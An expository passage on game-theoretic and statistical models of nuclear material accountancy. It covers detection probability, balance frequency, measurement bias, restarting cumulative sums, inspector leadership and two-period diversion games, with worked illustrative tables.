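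Frequent balances can greatly improve detection of particular diversion plans. In *Investigations on Detection Sensitivity of the NRTA Method*, Gupta, Bicking and Koutsouvelis (1985) simulated near-real-time accountancy (NRTA), in which balances are closed at short intervals while the plant is running, for reprocessing plants with throughputs from 100 to 1,000 tonnes a year. They tried seven diversion scenarios, from abrupt to protracted removal, with a false alarm rate of 5%. For several of these scenarios, under some operating conditions, both the detectable amount and the detection time improved by a factor of 10 to 20 over annual stocktakings.

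This doesn't contradict Avenhaus and Frick, because Gupta and colleagues fixed the scenarios in advance. An abrupt removal is easier to detect in a short balance, which contains less flow error. In the plant above, the error is 2.3 kg for a month and 8 kg for a year. A diverter who spreads the loss over many months avoids having the whole loss compared with the smaller monthly error.

Balances can also be subdivided in space, by splitting a plant into several accounting areas. The 1981 paper by Avenhaus and Jaech covers subdivision in both time and space. The mathematics is the same, because a transfer from one area to the next is a shipment in the first balance and a receipt in the second, so its measurement error cancels when the balances are added, just as the error in an intermediate stocktaking does.

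In an illustrative plant with two areas, the measured transfer between them has an error variance of 5 kg², and all other measurements contribute 6 kg² in the first area and 10 kg² in the second. The material balance differences for the two areas then have variances of 11 and 15 kg² and a covariance of −5 kg². The rows of the covariance matrix sum to 6 and 10 kg², so the diverter takes three eighths of the total from the first area and five eighths from the second. The variance of the summed differences is 16 kg², the same as if the inspector had drawn one boundary around the whole plant. Measuring the transfer helps to locate a loss but doesn't raise the guaranteed probability of detecting it.

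### Earlier detection, up to a point

With one balance a year, the inspector can't detect a diversion before the year ends. Avenhaus and Frick therefore also calculated the expected detection time, the average time until an inventory difference first exceeds its threshold. One of their two definitions treats a diversion that no test detects during the year as detected one period after the year ends. The other averages only over cases in which some test detects the diversion.

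Applied to their plant, with 32 kg diverted and α at 5%, the two definitions give these results:

| Periods per year | Detection probability | Expected time, misses counted | Expected time, misses left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 12.1 months | 12.0 months |
| 2 | 97% | 7.3 months | 6.9 months |
| 3 | 93% | 6.7 months | 5.9 months |
| 4 | 88% | 6.8 months | 5.7 months |
| 6 | 79% | 7.3 months | 5.5 months |
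| 12 | 59% | 8.7 months | 5.6 months |

As the number of stocktakings grows, the average time to detection first falls and then rises, whether or not misses are counted. The first few extra stocktakings make earlier detection possible while each test is still strong. After that, the tests become so weak that the diverter usually passes several before one raises an alarm. Counting misses raises the average further as they become more common. If they are left out, the average approaches six months, because with very many weak tests detection is about equally likely at any time of the year.

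Measuring detection time only for diversions that are detected can make a poor scheme look good. Monthly tests are slightly faster than quarterly ones by this measure, but they miss 41% of diversions compared with 12%. The other definition, which assigns a delay to each miss, also favours frequent tests because that delay is smaller when periods are shorter. Avenhaus later wrote that there was no natural value for this delay.

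Avenhaus and Frick recommended fixing a minimum detection probability and then closing as many balances as it allows, rather than minimizing either time. In the example, a minimum of 95% allows two periods a year, 90% allows three and 85% allows four. The rule doesn't specify how high the minimum should be. Shea and colleagues, whom Avenhaus quotes, said in 1981 that IAEA safeguards never gave timeliness the same importance as detection sensitivity.

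The rule applies only if the inspector tests each period separately. If the inspector uses the cumulative test at the end of the year, intermediate balances do not lower the probability of detection, and the inspector can still use them afterwards to estimate when a loss occurred.

### From one year to many

So far the year has been fixed and only the number of periods within it has changed. Suppose instead that the inspector closes one balance a year and adds up the differences over n years. Let c be the error variance of a stocktaking and f the variance of the random errors in one year's flows. There may also be a bias that stays the same from year to year, such as a scale at the plant's entrance that always reads too high. The inspector doesn't know its size, but knows that its standard deviation is s kilograms a year. The variance of the sum is then

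V = 2c + nf + n²s²

When the material balances for n periods are added, only the first and last stocktakings remain in the sum, however large n is. Random errors in measuring the flows partly cancel, so their variance grows in proportion to n, while a bias repeats every period and its variance grows with n².

The total loss divided by √V is its visibility, the number of standard errors by which it shifts the sum. The detection probability is Φ(visibility − U(1−α)). For a diverter who wants a fixed total M and for one who removes a fixed amount r every year, the visibilities are:

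- Fixed total: M / √(2c + nf + n²s²)
- Fixed yearly removal: r / √(2c/n² + f/n + s²)

A longer record makes it harder to detect diversion of a fixed total but easier to detect removal of a fixed amount each year. The next table shows this for an illustrative plant with a random flow error of 8 kg a year and negligible stocktaking errors. In the cases with a bias, its standard deviation is 4 kg a year. The inspector applies the cumulative test once, at the end of the record, with α at 5%. Each cell gives the visibility and the detection probability.

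| Length of record | 32 kg in total, no bias | 32 kg in total, with bias | 8 kg every year, no bias | 8 kg every year, with bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.0; 99% | 3.6; 97% | 1.0; 26% | 0.9; 23% |
| 5 years | 1.8; 56% | 1.2; 33% | 2.2; 72% | 1.5; 44% |
| 20 years | 0.9; 23% | 0.4; 10% | 4.5; 99.8% | 1.8; 57% |

A diverter who needs 32 kg only once benefits from a long record. If the inspector knew which year the whole loss occurred in, testing that year alone would detect it with 99% probability. Including nineteen years without losses in the test reduces this to 23%, because those years add only errors.

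A diverter who needs a steady supply has the opposite problem. Without a bias, and with negligible stocktaking errors, the visibility is r√(n/f), so it doubles every time the record becomes four times as long. But material keeps leaving while the evidence accumulates. To reach a detection probability of 95% with an α of 5%, the visibility has to be about 3.29, which requires

n = 10.8 · f/r²

years. At 8 kg a year this takes about 11 years, and by then the diverter has about 87 kg. At 4 kg a year it takes about 43 years, and the diverter has about 173 kg. Halving the yearly removal makes the wait four times as long and doubles the amount that leaves before the test becomes reliable. The theory therefore gives a patient diverter an advantage even against an inspector with a perfect memory, unless the material has to arrive by some deadline.

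A bias makes detection harder because the visibility can't exceed r/s, however long the record is. In the table this limit is 8/4 = 2, which corresponds to a detection probability of 64%. After 20 years the diverter has removed 160 kg and still has a 43% chance of escaping detection. The random part of the error matters more than the bias only while n is below f/s², which is four years in this plant, and waiting longer than that adds little to the chance of detection.

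The limit also shows which diversion rates the inspector can never detect reliably. If r is less than 1.645s, or 6.6 kg a year here, the cumulative test with an α of 5% is more likely to miss the diversion than detect it, even after a century. A detection probability of 95% requires r to be at least 3.29s, or about 13 kg a year. The only remedy within the material accounts is to reduce s, which more stocktakings or more years will not do.

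One way to reduce the effect of a persistent bias is to recalibrate the instruments against independent standards, though inspectors gain nothing if they use the same faulty standard every time. If recalibration every k years replaces the old bias with a new, unrelated one, the biases partly cancel. When n is a multiple of k, they contribute nks² to V instead of n²s², and the visibility again grows with √n. With recalibration every five years, the detection probability for 8 kg a year over 20 years rises from 57% to 91%.

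Estimating the bias from the inventory differences is less promising, because a scale bias of 8 kg a year can shift the differences in the same way as a thief who removes 8 kg a year. In *Smoothing and Time Series Modeling of Nuclear Material Accounting Data*, Burr and Hamada (2014) smoothed the sequence of differences or fitted a time series model to it, then tested the residuals for a protracted diversion, without relying on an estimated covariance matrix. Such methods can estimate how the differences normally vary. But if a constant removal was already under way when the record began, the inspector can't separate it from a constant bias using that record alone and needs outside evidence about the instruments.

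### Restarting the sum

An inspector can restart the sum at zero at the beginning of each reference period, for example every year, instead of carrying it forward indefinitely. Avenhaus gave a political reason for doing this. States without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty want the safeguards authority to declare at regular dates that no material has been diverted, provided it finds no significant difference. He doubted that this demand was compatible with a procedure in which all past differences affect the judgment of the current one. Under such a procedure, a state's 2024 figures could contribute to an alarm in 2027, even if the authority had already declared that no material was diverted in 2024.

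Restarting turns a long record into a series of separate tests, so the overall false alarm probability must again be divided among them. If every yearly test has an α of 5%, an honest operator has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 years. To keep that chance at 5%, each yearly test can have an α of only about 0.26%.

The following comparison applies the second convention to the illustrative plant, with no bias. Each rule has a false alarm probability of 5% over 20 years.

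| When the sum restarts | 8 kg every year | 32 kg spread evenly over 20 years | 32 kg in a single year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 99.8% | 23% | 23% |
| Every 5 years | 94% | 14% | 35% |
| Every year | 52% | 9% | 89% |

Restarting the sum each year protects well against a large loss within one year, because errors from earlier years do not obscure it. It protects poorly against a diverter who takes 8 kg every year, because each restart discards the earlier evidence and the diverter faces the same weak test twenty times. A five-year sum is a reasonable compromise for detecting steady removal but loses most of the protection against a sudden loss.

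The 89% also assumes that the diverter takes all 32 kg between two restarts of the sum. A diverter who knows when the sum restarts can take 16 kg just before that date and 16 kg just after it. The yearly tests then have only a 41% chance of detecting the same 32 kg, even though it disappears within a few weeks. Keeping the restart date secret would make this split harder to plan, but the authority could hardly do so if it published its conclusions every year.

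Restarting also does not remove a shared bias. Every yearly difference still contains it, and if it makes losses look smaller, it does so in all the tests. The tests are therefore not independent, so multiplying their miss probabilities would overstate the chance that at least one of them detects a steady diversion.

The restart date can also depend on the data, as in Page's test, which starts again whenever its running sum falls below zero. Avenhaus describes the test as a series of runs, each ending in a restart or an alarm. If a run lasts N periods on average and ends in a restart with probability P, the expected time until an alarm is N/(1 − P) periods. For example, if an honest operator's runs last two years on average and one in twenty ends in an alarm, the expected time until a false alarm is 40 years.

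This expected time, known as the average run length, takes the place of α when a record has no fixed end. If an inspector tests every year with the same positive false alarm probability, and the tests are independent, an honest operator is certain to face a false alarm eventually. The overall false alarm probability is then 1 for every such test, so it can't be used to compare them. The average run length is finite and can be compared. For yearly tests at 5%, it is 1/0.05, or 20 years. The inspector wants a long run length for honest operators and a short one for diverters. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) derives these two criteria from a game with an endless record, in which the players' payoffs depend on when an alarm occurs and the inspector announces the test in advance.

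## Who sets the false alarm rate, and how likely is diversion?

The results so far take the false alarm probability α as given. The zero-sum game can't determine α, because the inspector in that game wants only a high detection probability. With the best test, this probability rises steadily with α, from 0 when α is 0 to 1 when α is 1. An inspector free to choose α would therefore set it to 1 and raise an alarm whatever the accounts showed. The zero-sum payoffs include no penalty for false alarms, since the game assumes that diversion takes place, and a false alarm can occur only when the operator is honest.

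Researchers in medicine and biology set the false alarm rate α by convention. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, argue that safeguards can't rely on convention, because a false alarm can seriously harm both players. Including these losses requires a second game, in which the operator can also choose to comply.

### Payoffs for compliance and diversion

Avenhaus and Zamir use the following payoffs. The first entry in each cell is the inspector's and the second is the operator's.

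| | Operator complies | Operator diverts M |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Alarm | −e, −h | −a, −b |

Payoffs are scaled so that an undetected diversion is worth 1 to the diverter and −1 to the inspector. A penalty of b = 9 means detection is nine times as bad for the diverter as success is good. The false alarm losses e and h are positive, e and a are below 1, and h is below b. The inspector loses something even when a diversion is detected, because safeguards are meant to deter diversion and have failed to do so. For this reason, some versions of the model also assume a is larger than e.

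The inspector chooses a test, and the operator diverts with probability q. For any given α, the players' interests in β, the chance of a miss, remain opposed, so the solution of the zero-sum game still applies. Only α and q remain open. The cumulative test gives the curve

β(α) = Φ(U(1−α) − M/√V)

where V, the variance of the sum, is σ² for a single period.

### The indifferent diverter

An operator who complies expects −hα. One who diverts gains 1 with probability β and loses b with probability 1 − β, and so expects (1 + b)β − b. The two are equal if

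β = (b − hα)/(1 + b)

The diverter is indifferent when the detection probability, 1 − β, equals (1 + hα)/(1 + b), which is close to 1/(1 + b) if false alarms are rare.

On a graph with α on the horizontal axis and β on the vertical, the condition is a straight line that slopes gently down from b/(1 + b) to (b − h)/(1 + b). The curve β(α) starts above this line, at β = 1, and ends below it, at β = 0. Because the curve is convex, it crosses the line exactly once. The equilibrium is at this crossing, and we call its false alarm probability α*.

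To the left of the crossing, the inspector misses so many diversions that the operator is sure to divert. An inspector who knew this would always raise an alarm, which means α = 1. To the right, the operator is sure to comply, so every alarm is false and the inspector would do best never to raise one, which means α = 0. Neither situation is stable, so the solution must lie at the crossing. The operator is willing to mix diversion with compliance only there, and the inspector has a reason to use a test only if both can occur. The probability of diversion is therefore strictly between 0 and 1.

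This argument depends on false alarms. Avenhaus also considers an arms control game without them, in which verification does not lower the inspector's payoff. The inspector then has no reason to stop verifying when the inspectee behaves lawfully, so lawful behavior is the inspectee's only equilibrium choice whenever β is below b/(1 + b), in the units used here.

The next table applies the model to the illustrative single-period plant, with σ = 4 kg and M = 8 kg, so M/σ = 2. The operator's loss from a false alarm is h = 0.2. The last column also uses the inspector's payoffs, e = 0.1 and a = 0.5. All the payoffs are illustrative.

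| Penalty b | Alarm threshold | α* | Detection probability | Probability of diversion q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.3 kg | 14% | 82% | 15% |
| 1 | 8.0 kg | 2.3% | 50% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 10.7 kg | 0.37% | 25% | 0.7% |
| 9 | 13.1 kg | 0.05% | 10% | 0.2% |

With b = 1, the condition is β = 0.5 − 0.1α. The threshold is then almost exactly 8 kg, the amount the diverter takes, so the difference after a diversion is about as likely to fall below it as above it. With b = 9, the condition is β = 0.9 − 0.02α. The threshold rises to 13.1 kg, so a diversion of 8 kg causes an alarm only if measurement error adds more than 5 kg.

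The operator's loss from a false alarm has little influence here. With b = 1, raising h from 0.2 to 0.8 increases α* only from 2.3% to 2.4%, because the operator rarely incurs this loss. For the two-period plant, where the standard deviation of the summed differences is 4.9 kg, b = 1 and h = 0.2 give an α* of about 5.3%. The conventional 5% is roughly right for that plant if the penalty equals the gain, but much too strict if the penalty is nine times the gain.

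In this equilibrium, more accurate measurement hardly changes the detection probability, because the diverter's payoffs determine it almost entirely. With b = 1, the detection probability stays at 50% when M/σ rises from 2 to 3. The inspector uses the better accounts to reduce false alarms from 2.3% to 0.13%, and the probability of diversion also falls, from 2.7% to 0.2%.

### Why the inspector's payoffs determine how often diversion occurs

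The diverter's payoffs and the measurement errors fix α*. The probability of diversion q must then be such that the inspector has no wish to change α*. Consider a record exactly at the alarm threshold. If a diversion has taken place, an alarm improves the inspector's payoff from −1 to −a, a gain of 1 − a. If not, it costs e. Let r be the likelihood ratio at the threshold, that is, how many times more probable such a record is after a diversion than under compliance. The inspector is indifferent if

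q · r · (1 − a) = (1 − q) · e

and therefore

q = e / (e + (1 − a)r)

For normal errors, r = exp(zM/√V − ½M²/V) with z = U(1−α*). The ratio is also the steepness of the curve β(α) at the crossing, which is the detection probability the inspector gains per unit of extra false alarm probability. In the plant above, r is about 7.3 for b = 1 and about 96 for b = 9.

Changing the inspector's payoffs changes q but leaves α* and the detection probability alone:

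| Inspector's payoffs | q with b = 1 | q with b = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| e = 0.1, a = 0.5 | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| e = 0.01, a = 0.5 | 0.3% | 0.02% |
| e = 0.1, a = 0.9 | 12% | 1.0% |

An inspector who strongly dislikes false alarms will use the threshold only if diversion is fairly likely. One who suffers almost as much from discovering a diversion as from missing it, as in the last row, also has little reason to raise an alarm. In either case, the diverter can exploit the inspector's reluctance by diverting more often. In this model, an inspectorate therefore has reason to protect its staff from blame for false alarms and for reporting diversions.

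This dependence on the opponent's payoffs is the "central paradox" in the title of *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025). In the paper's simple game, an inspector decides whether to inspect a citizen, and the citizen decides whether to commit a crime. At equilibrium, the crime rate is the cost of an inspection divided by the inspector's reward for catching a criminal, and the inspection rate is the gain from crime divided by the punishment. A harsher punishment therefore reduces the inspection rate but doesn't change the crime rate.

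Avenhaus and Zamir obtain the same pattern for an inspector who has no useful data and can only raise alarms at random. Then β = 1 − α, and the solution is α* = 1/(1 + b − h) and q = e/(1 + e − a). With e = 0.1 and a = 0.5, the operator diverts with a probability of about 17%, whatever the penalty. In material accountancy, a heavier penalty does reduce diversion, because the inspector responds by setting a higher threshold. A record that exceeds a higher threshold is stronger evidence of diversion, so even a small prior probability of diversion justifies an alarm.

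It is harder to say what q means for a real state, which presumably doesn't decide by lottery whether to break a treaty. It can mean the inspector's degree of belief that this state is diverting, or how often states in the same position divert. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* treats the assumption that players are perfectly rational and randomize deliberately as a limitation, and replaces it with an evolutionary model. The values of q in the tables are best understood as comparisons between incentives and are poor forecasts of diversion.

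### Can a heavier penalty replace detection?

According to the model, a heavier penalty lets the inspector raise alarms less often. Raising the penalty b from 1 to 9 cuts false alarms by a factor of about 45 and the probability of diversion by a factor of about 13. The probability that a diversion occurs and goes undetected, qβ, falls from 1.3% to 0.2%, even though the inspector misses nine out of ten diversions at b = 9. The operator also gains, because its equilibrium payoff, −hα*, moves closer to zero.

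This works only if the state expects to be penalized when it is caught. Suppose the inspector sets the test for b = 9, but the state believes that other governments will impose the penalty in only one detected case out of three and otherwise do nothing. The expected penalty for a detected diversion is then 3. Diversion succeeds with a probability of 90%, and the expected payoff is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so the state will certainly divert. To remove the incentive, the inspector would need a detection probability of 25% rather than 10%.

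The opposite mistake is much less serious. An inspector who sets the test for b = 1 when the penalty is really 9 raises false alarms in 2.3% of cases instead of 0.05%, but the operator would expect to lose about 4 from diverting. An inspector who is unsure of the penalty should therefore assume a low value, although this gives up part of the reduction in false alarms that the heavier penalty seemed to allow.

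In practice, nobody knows these payoffs. Avenhaus and Okada wrote in 1992 that analysts often can't estimate even their ranges. They pointed out that the inspector needs payoffs only to choose α, and that this choice requires only two ratios of the diverter's payoffs, which correspond to b and h on the scale used here. The inspector's own payoffs affect q but not the test.

Specifying even two ratios is hard when the inspector deals with many states. Avenhaus and Krieger describe a controversy within the IAEA over this point. For a single state, choosing payoffs is equivalent to choosing a required detection probability, so a technical target can replace a political judgment, but this doesn't work for several states with different incentives. In the example above, deterring one state requires a detection probability of 50% and deterring another requires only 10%, so a uniform target either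 fails to deter the first or causes needless false alarms in the second. When IAEA administrators nevertheless looked for a common value, the American statistician Carl Bennett remarked that they wanted "a technical solution of a political problem".

### Announcing the test in advance

In *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, Maschler (1966) found a way to avoid the cheating that a mixed equilibrium allows. The inspector can announce a strategy in advance, but the other player has promised to comply and so can't openly threaten to cheat. The inspector can therefore act as a leader, who commits to a strategy before the other player chooses, like the firm that fixes its output first in Heinrich von Stackelberg's model of competing firms.

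In material accountancy, the leader announces a test and its false alarm rate α. The diverter can then calculate β(α) and choose the better option. The following table shows the results for the illustrative plant with M/σ = 2, b = 1, h = 0.2, e = 0.1 and a = 0.5.

| Announced α | Operator's payoff from diverting | Operator's payoff from complying | Operator's choice | Inspector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
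| 1% | 0.256 | −0.002 | diverts | −0.81 |
| 2.3% (α*) | −0.005 | −0.005 | indifferent, complies | −0.0023 |
| 2.5% | −0.032 | −0.005 | complies | −0.0025 |
| 5% | −0.277 | −0.010 | complies | −0.0050 |

If the inspector announces a false alarm rate below α*, the operator diverts and the inspector's loss is large. At α*, the loss drops almost to zero, and above α* it rises again because a stricter test only produces more false alarms. The inspector's best announcement is therefore α*, the same rate as in the game without an announcement. Announcing it reduces the probability of diversion from 2.7% to zero and the inspector's expected loss from 0.022 to 0.0023, but doesn't change the operator's payoff.

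At α* the operator is indifferent between complying and diverting, so its compliance needs an explanation. Maschler assumed that an indifferent player chooses whatever is better for the other, and added that the inspector could otherwise get almost the same result with a slightly stricter test. A later argument, which von Stengel (2014) credits in *Recursive Inspection Games* to Avenhaus, Okada and Zamir (1991), builds on this second point to prove that the operator complies at α* in the only equilibrium of the leadership game. If the operator diverted with positive probability at α*, the inspector would prefer an α just above α*, and for any such α would prefer one still closer to α*. No announcement would then be best, so there would be no equilibrium.

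An inspector need not depend on this subtlety. Avenhaus and Zamir recommend a test slightly stricter than the equilibrium one, so that the operator strictly prefers to comply. In the table, raising the false alarm rate from 2.3% to 2.5% lowers the inspector's payoff by only 0.0002 and makes diversion clearly worse than compliance for the operator.

Leadership also answers a complaint that Avenhaus reports from arms control officials and political scientists. They object that game theorists always assume a state might cheat on an agreement it has ratified. In the leadership equilibrium the state complies, but showing that compliance is its best choice requires calculating what it would gain by cheating.

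### When the inspector doesn't know the diverter's payoffs

The announcement in the table works because the inspector knows b and h. In 1991, Avenhaus, Okada and Zamir extended leadership to games of incomplete information, in which a player is uncertain about the other's payoffs. Suppose, for example, that the inspector of the same plant faces a state whose penalty is either b = 1 or b = 9, and can't tell which. Announcing an α of 2.3% deters both kinds of state, but announcing 0.05% deters only the kind with the heavier penalty. A state with the lighter penalty would then divert and escape detection nine times out of ten.

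With e = 0.1 and a = 0.5, the inspector loses 0.0023 to false alarms under the stricter test, and 0.95 under the laxer test if the state has b = 1. The inspector should therefore choose the stricter test unless the probability of facing such a state is below about 0.24%, in which case it is better to risk a diversion than to burden everyone with false alarms. Leadership thus no longer guarantees compliance when the payoffs are uncertain, although in this example the inspector would have to be very confident that the state does not have b = 1 before accepting the risk.

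Adding states that have even less to fear raises the false alarm rate needed for full deterrence. Deterring a state with b = 0.25 would require an α of 14%. If the same rule has to apply to everyone, about one honest operator in seven would face a false alarm in order to deter a state that may not exist.

### Can the inspector be held to the announcement?

The leadership argument depends entirely on commitment. If the announcement succeeds, the operator complies and the inspector knows it. Any difference above the threshold must then be a measurement error, so the inspector would rather not raise an alarm, which would lower its payoff by e. But an operator who foresees this will divert, and the players are back in the game without leadership. Avenhaus and Zamir use the same reasoning to show that complying with certainty can't be an equilibrium when the players choose simultaneously.

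Von Stengel considers an inspector who uses a "roulette wheel" or a similar device with verifiable probabilities to decide whether to inspect, which makes it possible to commit to random inspections. Committing to an alarm threshold is a different problem, because the inspector has to carry out an unwelcome decision after seeing the data. In the model of Avenhaus and Okada, both players see the inventory difference, so the operator could tell whether the inspector had kept to the announced rule. But the operator has no reason to complain if the inspector fails to raise an alarm, since an honest operator would be glad to avoid a false alarm and a diverter would benefit even more. Only outsiders, such as the other parties to a treaty, want the rule enforced, and they can enforce it only if they see the figures too.

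An inspector who deals with many operators for many years has a stronger motive to do what it announced, since ignoring one alarm could weaken deterrence of all the other operators. Avenhaus and Okada state that various international safeguards systems use the leadership principle. Agreed rules can also provide some of the commitment. According to Avenhaus and Krieger, the international community agrees on the IAEA's inspection procedures and the frequency of its interim inspections, and provides the budget accordingly.

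Avenhaus and Krieger also analyze a game in which the inspector must carry out one interim inspection with a fixed α and chooses only its date. Lawful behavior can then be an equilibrium without any announcement, provided that the penalty is large enough compared with what the operator gains from each additional month before detection. Because α is fixed, the inspector can't respond to a lawful operator by abandoning the test. For the same reason, a treaty that prescribes the threshold and requires an investigation whenever a difference exceeds it would give the inspector more credibility than a promise to be strict.

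## What changes when early detection matters and the diverter can stop?

An inspector who gains nothing from early detection never raises an alarm early, because waiting does no harm and the next inventory difference may explain the last one. Avenhaus and Zamir then studied a two-period game in which early detection has value. In this game, the diverter can also look at the first inventory difference before deciding whether to finish the diversion.

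### The game move by move

The critical amount is the unit, so a complete diversion is 1.

1. The diverter removes an amount m between 0 and 1 in period 1. An honest operator chooses m = 0.
2. Both players see the first inventory difference x1, which is normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation σ1.
3. The inspector either raises an alarm, which ends the game, or waits.
4. If the inspector waits, the diverter either completes the diversion by removing the remaining 1 − m, or retreats and removes nothing more.
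5. Both players see the second difference x2, and the inspector decides for the last time whether to raise an alarm.

The diverter has only two options in period 2 because, as before, a diversion has value only if it reaches the critical amount. An operator who took nothing in period 1 has the same two options, but "completing" then means taking the whole critical amount at once.

The first difference helps to predict the second because the two share a stocktaking. If the diverter retreats, the expected value of x2 is ρ(σ2/σ1)(x1 − m), where σ2 is the standard deviation of the second difference and ρ is the correlation between the two. If the diverter completes, the expected value is higher by 1 − m. Only the diverter knows m, so only the diverter can calculate x1 − m, the measurement error of period 1.

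In the general version of the game, the players' losses from an alarm depend on how much is missing. A larger removal makes the alarm more justified, which spares the inspector's reputation, and it also provokes a heavier punishment. For their calculations, Avenhaus and Zamir held both losses constant:

| How the game ends | Inspector | Diverter |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm after period 1 | −a | −b |
| Alarm after period 2 | −a − d·m | −b |
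| No alarm, diversion completed | −1 − d·m | 1 |
| No alarm, diverter retreated | −d·m | 0 |

The inspector now loses an additional d·m if material diverted in period 1 is still undetected when period 2 begins. An immediate alarm avoids this loss. The diverter gains nothing from the delay in detection. Each player loses as much from a false alarm as from a justified one, so e = a and h = b in the basic payoff table.

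### Thresholds on both sides

Avenhaus and Zamir prove that if ρ is negative and not extreme, both players use thresholds in any equilibrium. The inspector raises an alarm after period 1 if x1 exceeds a value c1. Otherwise the inspector raises one after period 2 if x2 exceeds a value c2(x1), which falls as x1 rises. A first difference just below c1 therefore makes the second test stricter.

A diverter who has taken m completes the diversion if x1 is at most x\*(m) and retreats otherwise. The limit x\*(m) rises with m, so a diverter who has already taken a lot is harder to deter. One reason is that less remains to be hidden. The other is that, for a given x1, a larger m means the measurement error in period 1 hid more of the loss. Part of that error comes from the shared stocktaking and reappears in period 2 as an apparent loss even if the diverter takes nothing more, so retreating offers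 less protection.

### Why the first removal has to be unpredictable

When early detection matters and the diverter can stop, there is no equilibrium in which the diverter takes a fixed amount m in period 1. Avenhaus and Zamir prove this by working out what would happen if the inspector knew m. In the game without a value for time, the diverter could always follow the same plan.

The inspector could subtract m from x1 to get the exact measurement error, and would be unsure only about whether the diverter completes the diversion. If the diverter were sure to complete after some values of x1, the inspector would be sure to raise an alarm at those values, and completing would be a mistake. If the diverter were sure to retreat, the inspector would raise no alarm, and completing would be safe. The diverter would therefore have to complete at random, with a probability that turns out to be the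 same for every x1. Since x1 would then be useless as evidence of diversion, the inspector would have no reason to act on it in period 1.

Against such an inspector, the diverter does best with m = 0, because a larger first removal leads to a stricter second test. The only remaining candidate for an equilibrium is that the diverter takes nothing in period 1 and then, with some probability, everything in period 2. But an inspector who is convinced that nothing leaves in period 1 will treat any loss in that period as a measurement error and correct the second difference for it. If ρ is −0.6 and the variances are equal, the corrected value is x2 + 0.6x1. Taking the whole amount in period 2 raises this value by 1, while taking it in period 1 raises it by only 0.6. The diverter would therefore switch to period 1, so this is not an equilibrium either.

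The first removal must therefore be random. Avenhaus and Zamir "strongly conjecture" that the operator chooses between only two values for it, zero and one positive amount m. They show that if the number of possible values is finite, zero must be one of them, and an operator who takes nothing in period 1 also takes nothing in period 2. If the conjecture is right, the operator complies with probability 1 − q, and with probability q takes m in period 1 and 1 − m in period 2.

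They also conclude that the diverter in this solution never retreats. Suppose a diverter who has taken m would retreat whenever x1 exceeded some value. Above that value, the inspector knows that nothing more will leave, so waiting until after period 2 to raise an alarm has no benefit and adds d·m to the inspector's loss. An inspector who intends to raise an alarm will therefore do it after period 1. The inspector could instead raise no alarm in either period. But c2 falls as x1 rises, so an inspector who did this at a high x1 would have to do the same at every lower x1, and diversion would be completely safe. The early alarm therefore ends the game before the diverter has a reason to retreat. If the diverter chose among several positive amounts, this argument would cover only the largest. Someone who had taken less might still retreat after an x1 too low for an early alarm.

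### The computed solutions

The equilibrium equations have no closed-form solution, so Avenhaus and Zamir solved them numerically for the two-value case. In the runs below, a is 0.8, the correlation is −0.6 and the two variances are equal. The published probabilities imply a standard deviation of 1 for each difference, so the measurement error in a period is as large as the critical amount. If the errors are independent, the middle stocktaking must also be less accurate than the other two, because three equally accurate ones can't produce a correlation below −0.5. This is plausible if the plant is still running at the middle stocktaking but has been cleaned out for the others.

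| Penalty b | Delay cost d | Share taken in period 1 | Early alarm if x1 exceeds | False alarm probability | Chance of a miss β | Probability of diversion q | Undetected diversion qβ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 1.04 | 50% | 14% | 87% | 12% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 57% | 12% | 86% | 11% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 62% | 11% | 85% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 3.28 | 8% | 61% | 61% | 37% |
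| 2 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 2.27 | 9% | 61% | 60% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.32 | 1.72 | 11% | 60% | 59% | 35% |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 4.89 | 2% | 84% | 41% | 35% |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 3.45 | 2% | 84% | 41% | 35% |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.43 | 2.64 | 2% | 84% | 40% | 34% |

The values of q are very high because of the choice of a, so the comparisons between rows are more informative than the values themselves. This inspector loses 0.8 by raising an alarm, even a justified one, and loses 1 if a diversion goes undetected. After period 2 the inspector therefore raises an alarm only if diversion is more than 80% likely given the record, and the operator takes advantage of this reluctance.

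### Why hurry pushes the diversion later

When b = 2, d = 0.2 and x1 = 2.27, the inspector considers diversion 79% likely. Waiting then has an expected loss of 0.79 × 0.2 × 0.44, or about 0.07. It also has an expected benefit of about 0.07, because the second difference may clear an honest operator. If x1 is any higher, the loss exceeds the benefit, so the inspector raises the alarm early. With a larger d, this happens at a lower x1, so c1 falls from 3.28 to 1.72 as d rises from 0.05 to 0.6.

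Without early alarms, both periods are equally good for the diverter, since the cumulative test depends only on the total. If the inspector sometimes acts on x1 alone, material taken in period 1 can set off the early alarm, and if it doesn't, it still counts in the final test. Material taken in period 2 faces only the final test, so the diverter moves part of the loss there. The effect is strongest when the penalty is low. At b = 0.4 the inspector needs a very strict test to make compliance attractive, so early alarms are common and the share taken in period 1 drops from 0.36 to 0.07.

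It doesn't drop to zero because the inspector adjusts the final test as well. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best final test against a known plan with equal variances raises an alarm if x2 + θx1 is too large, with

θ = (m − ρ(1 − m)) / (1 − m − ρm)

For an even split, θ is 1, which gives the cumulative test. If the inspector expects less to leave in period 1, x1 is weaker evidence and gets a lower weight. At b = 0.4, θ is then 0.87, 0.72 and 0.65 for the three values of d. The lower weight makes a removal in period 1 harder to detect at the end, which offsets the diverter's risk of an early alarm. The two effects balance at the equilibrium value of m.

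The later timing also spares the inspector much of the harm from delay. At b = 0.4, a twelvefold increase in d raises d·m only from 0.018 to 0.042. At b = 2, where the diverter moves less of the loss to later periods, the same increase raises d·m from 0.025 to 0.19.

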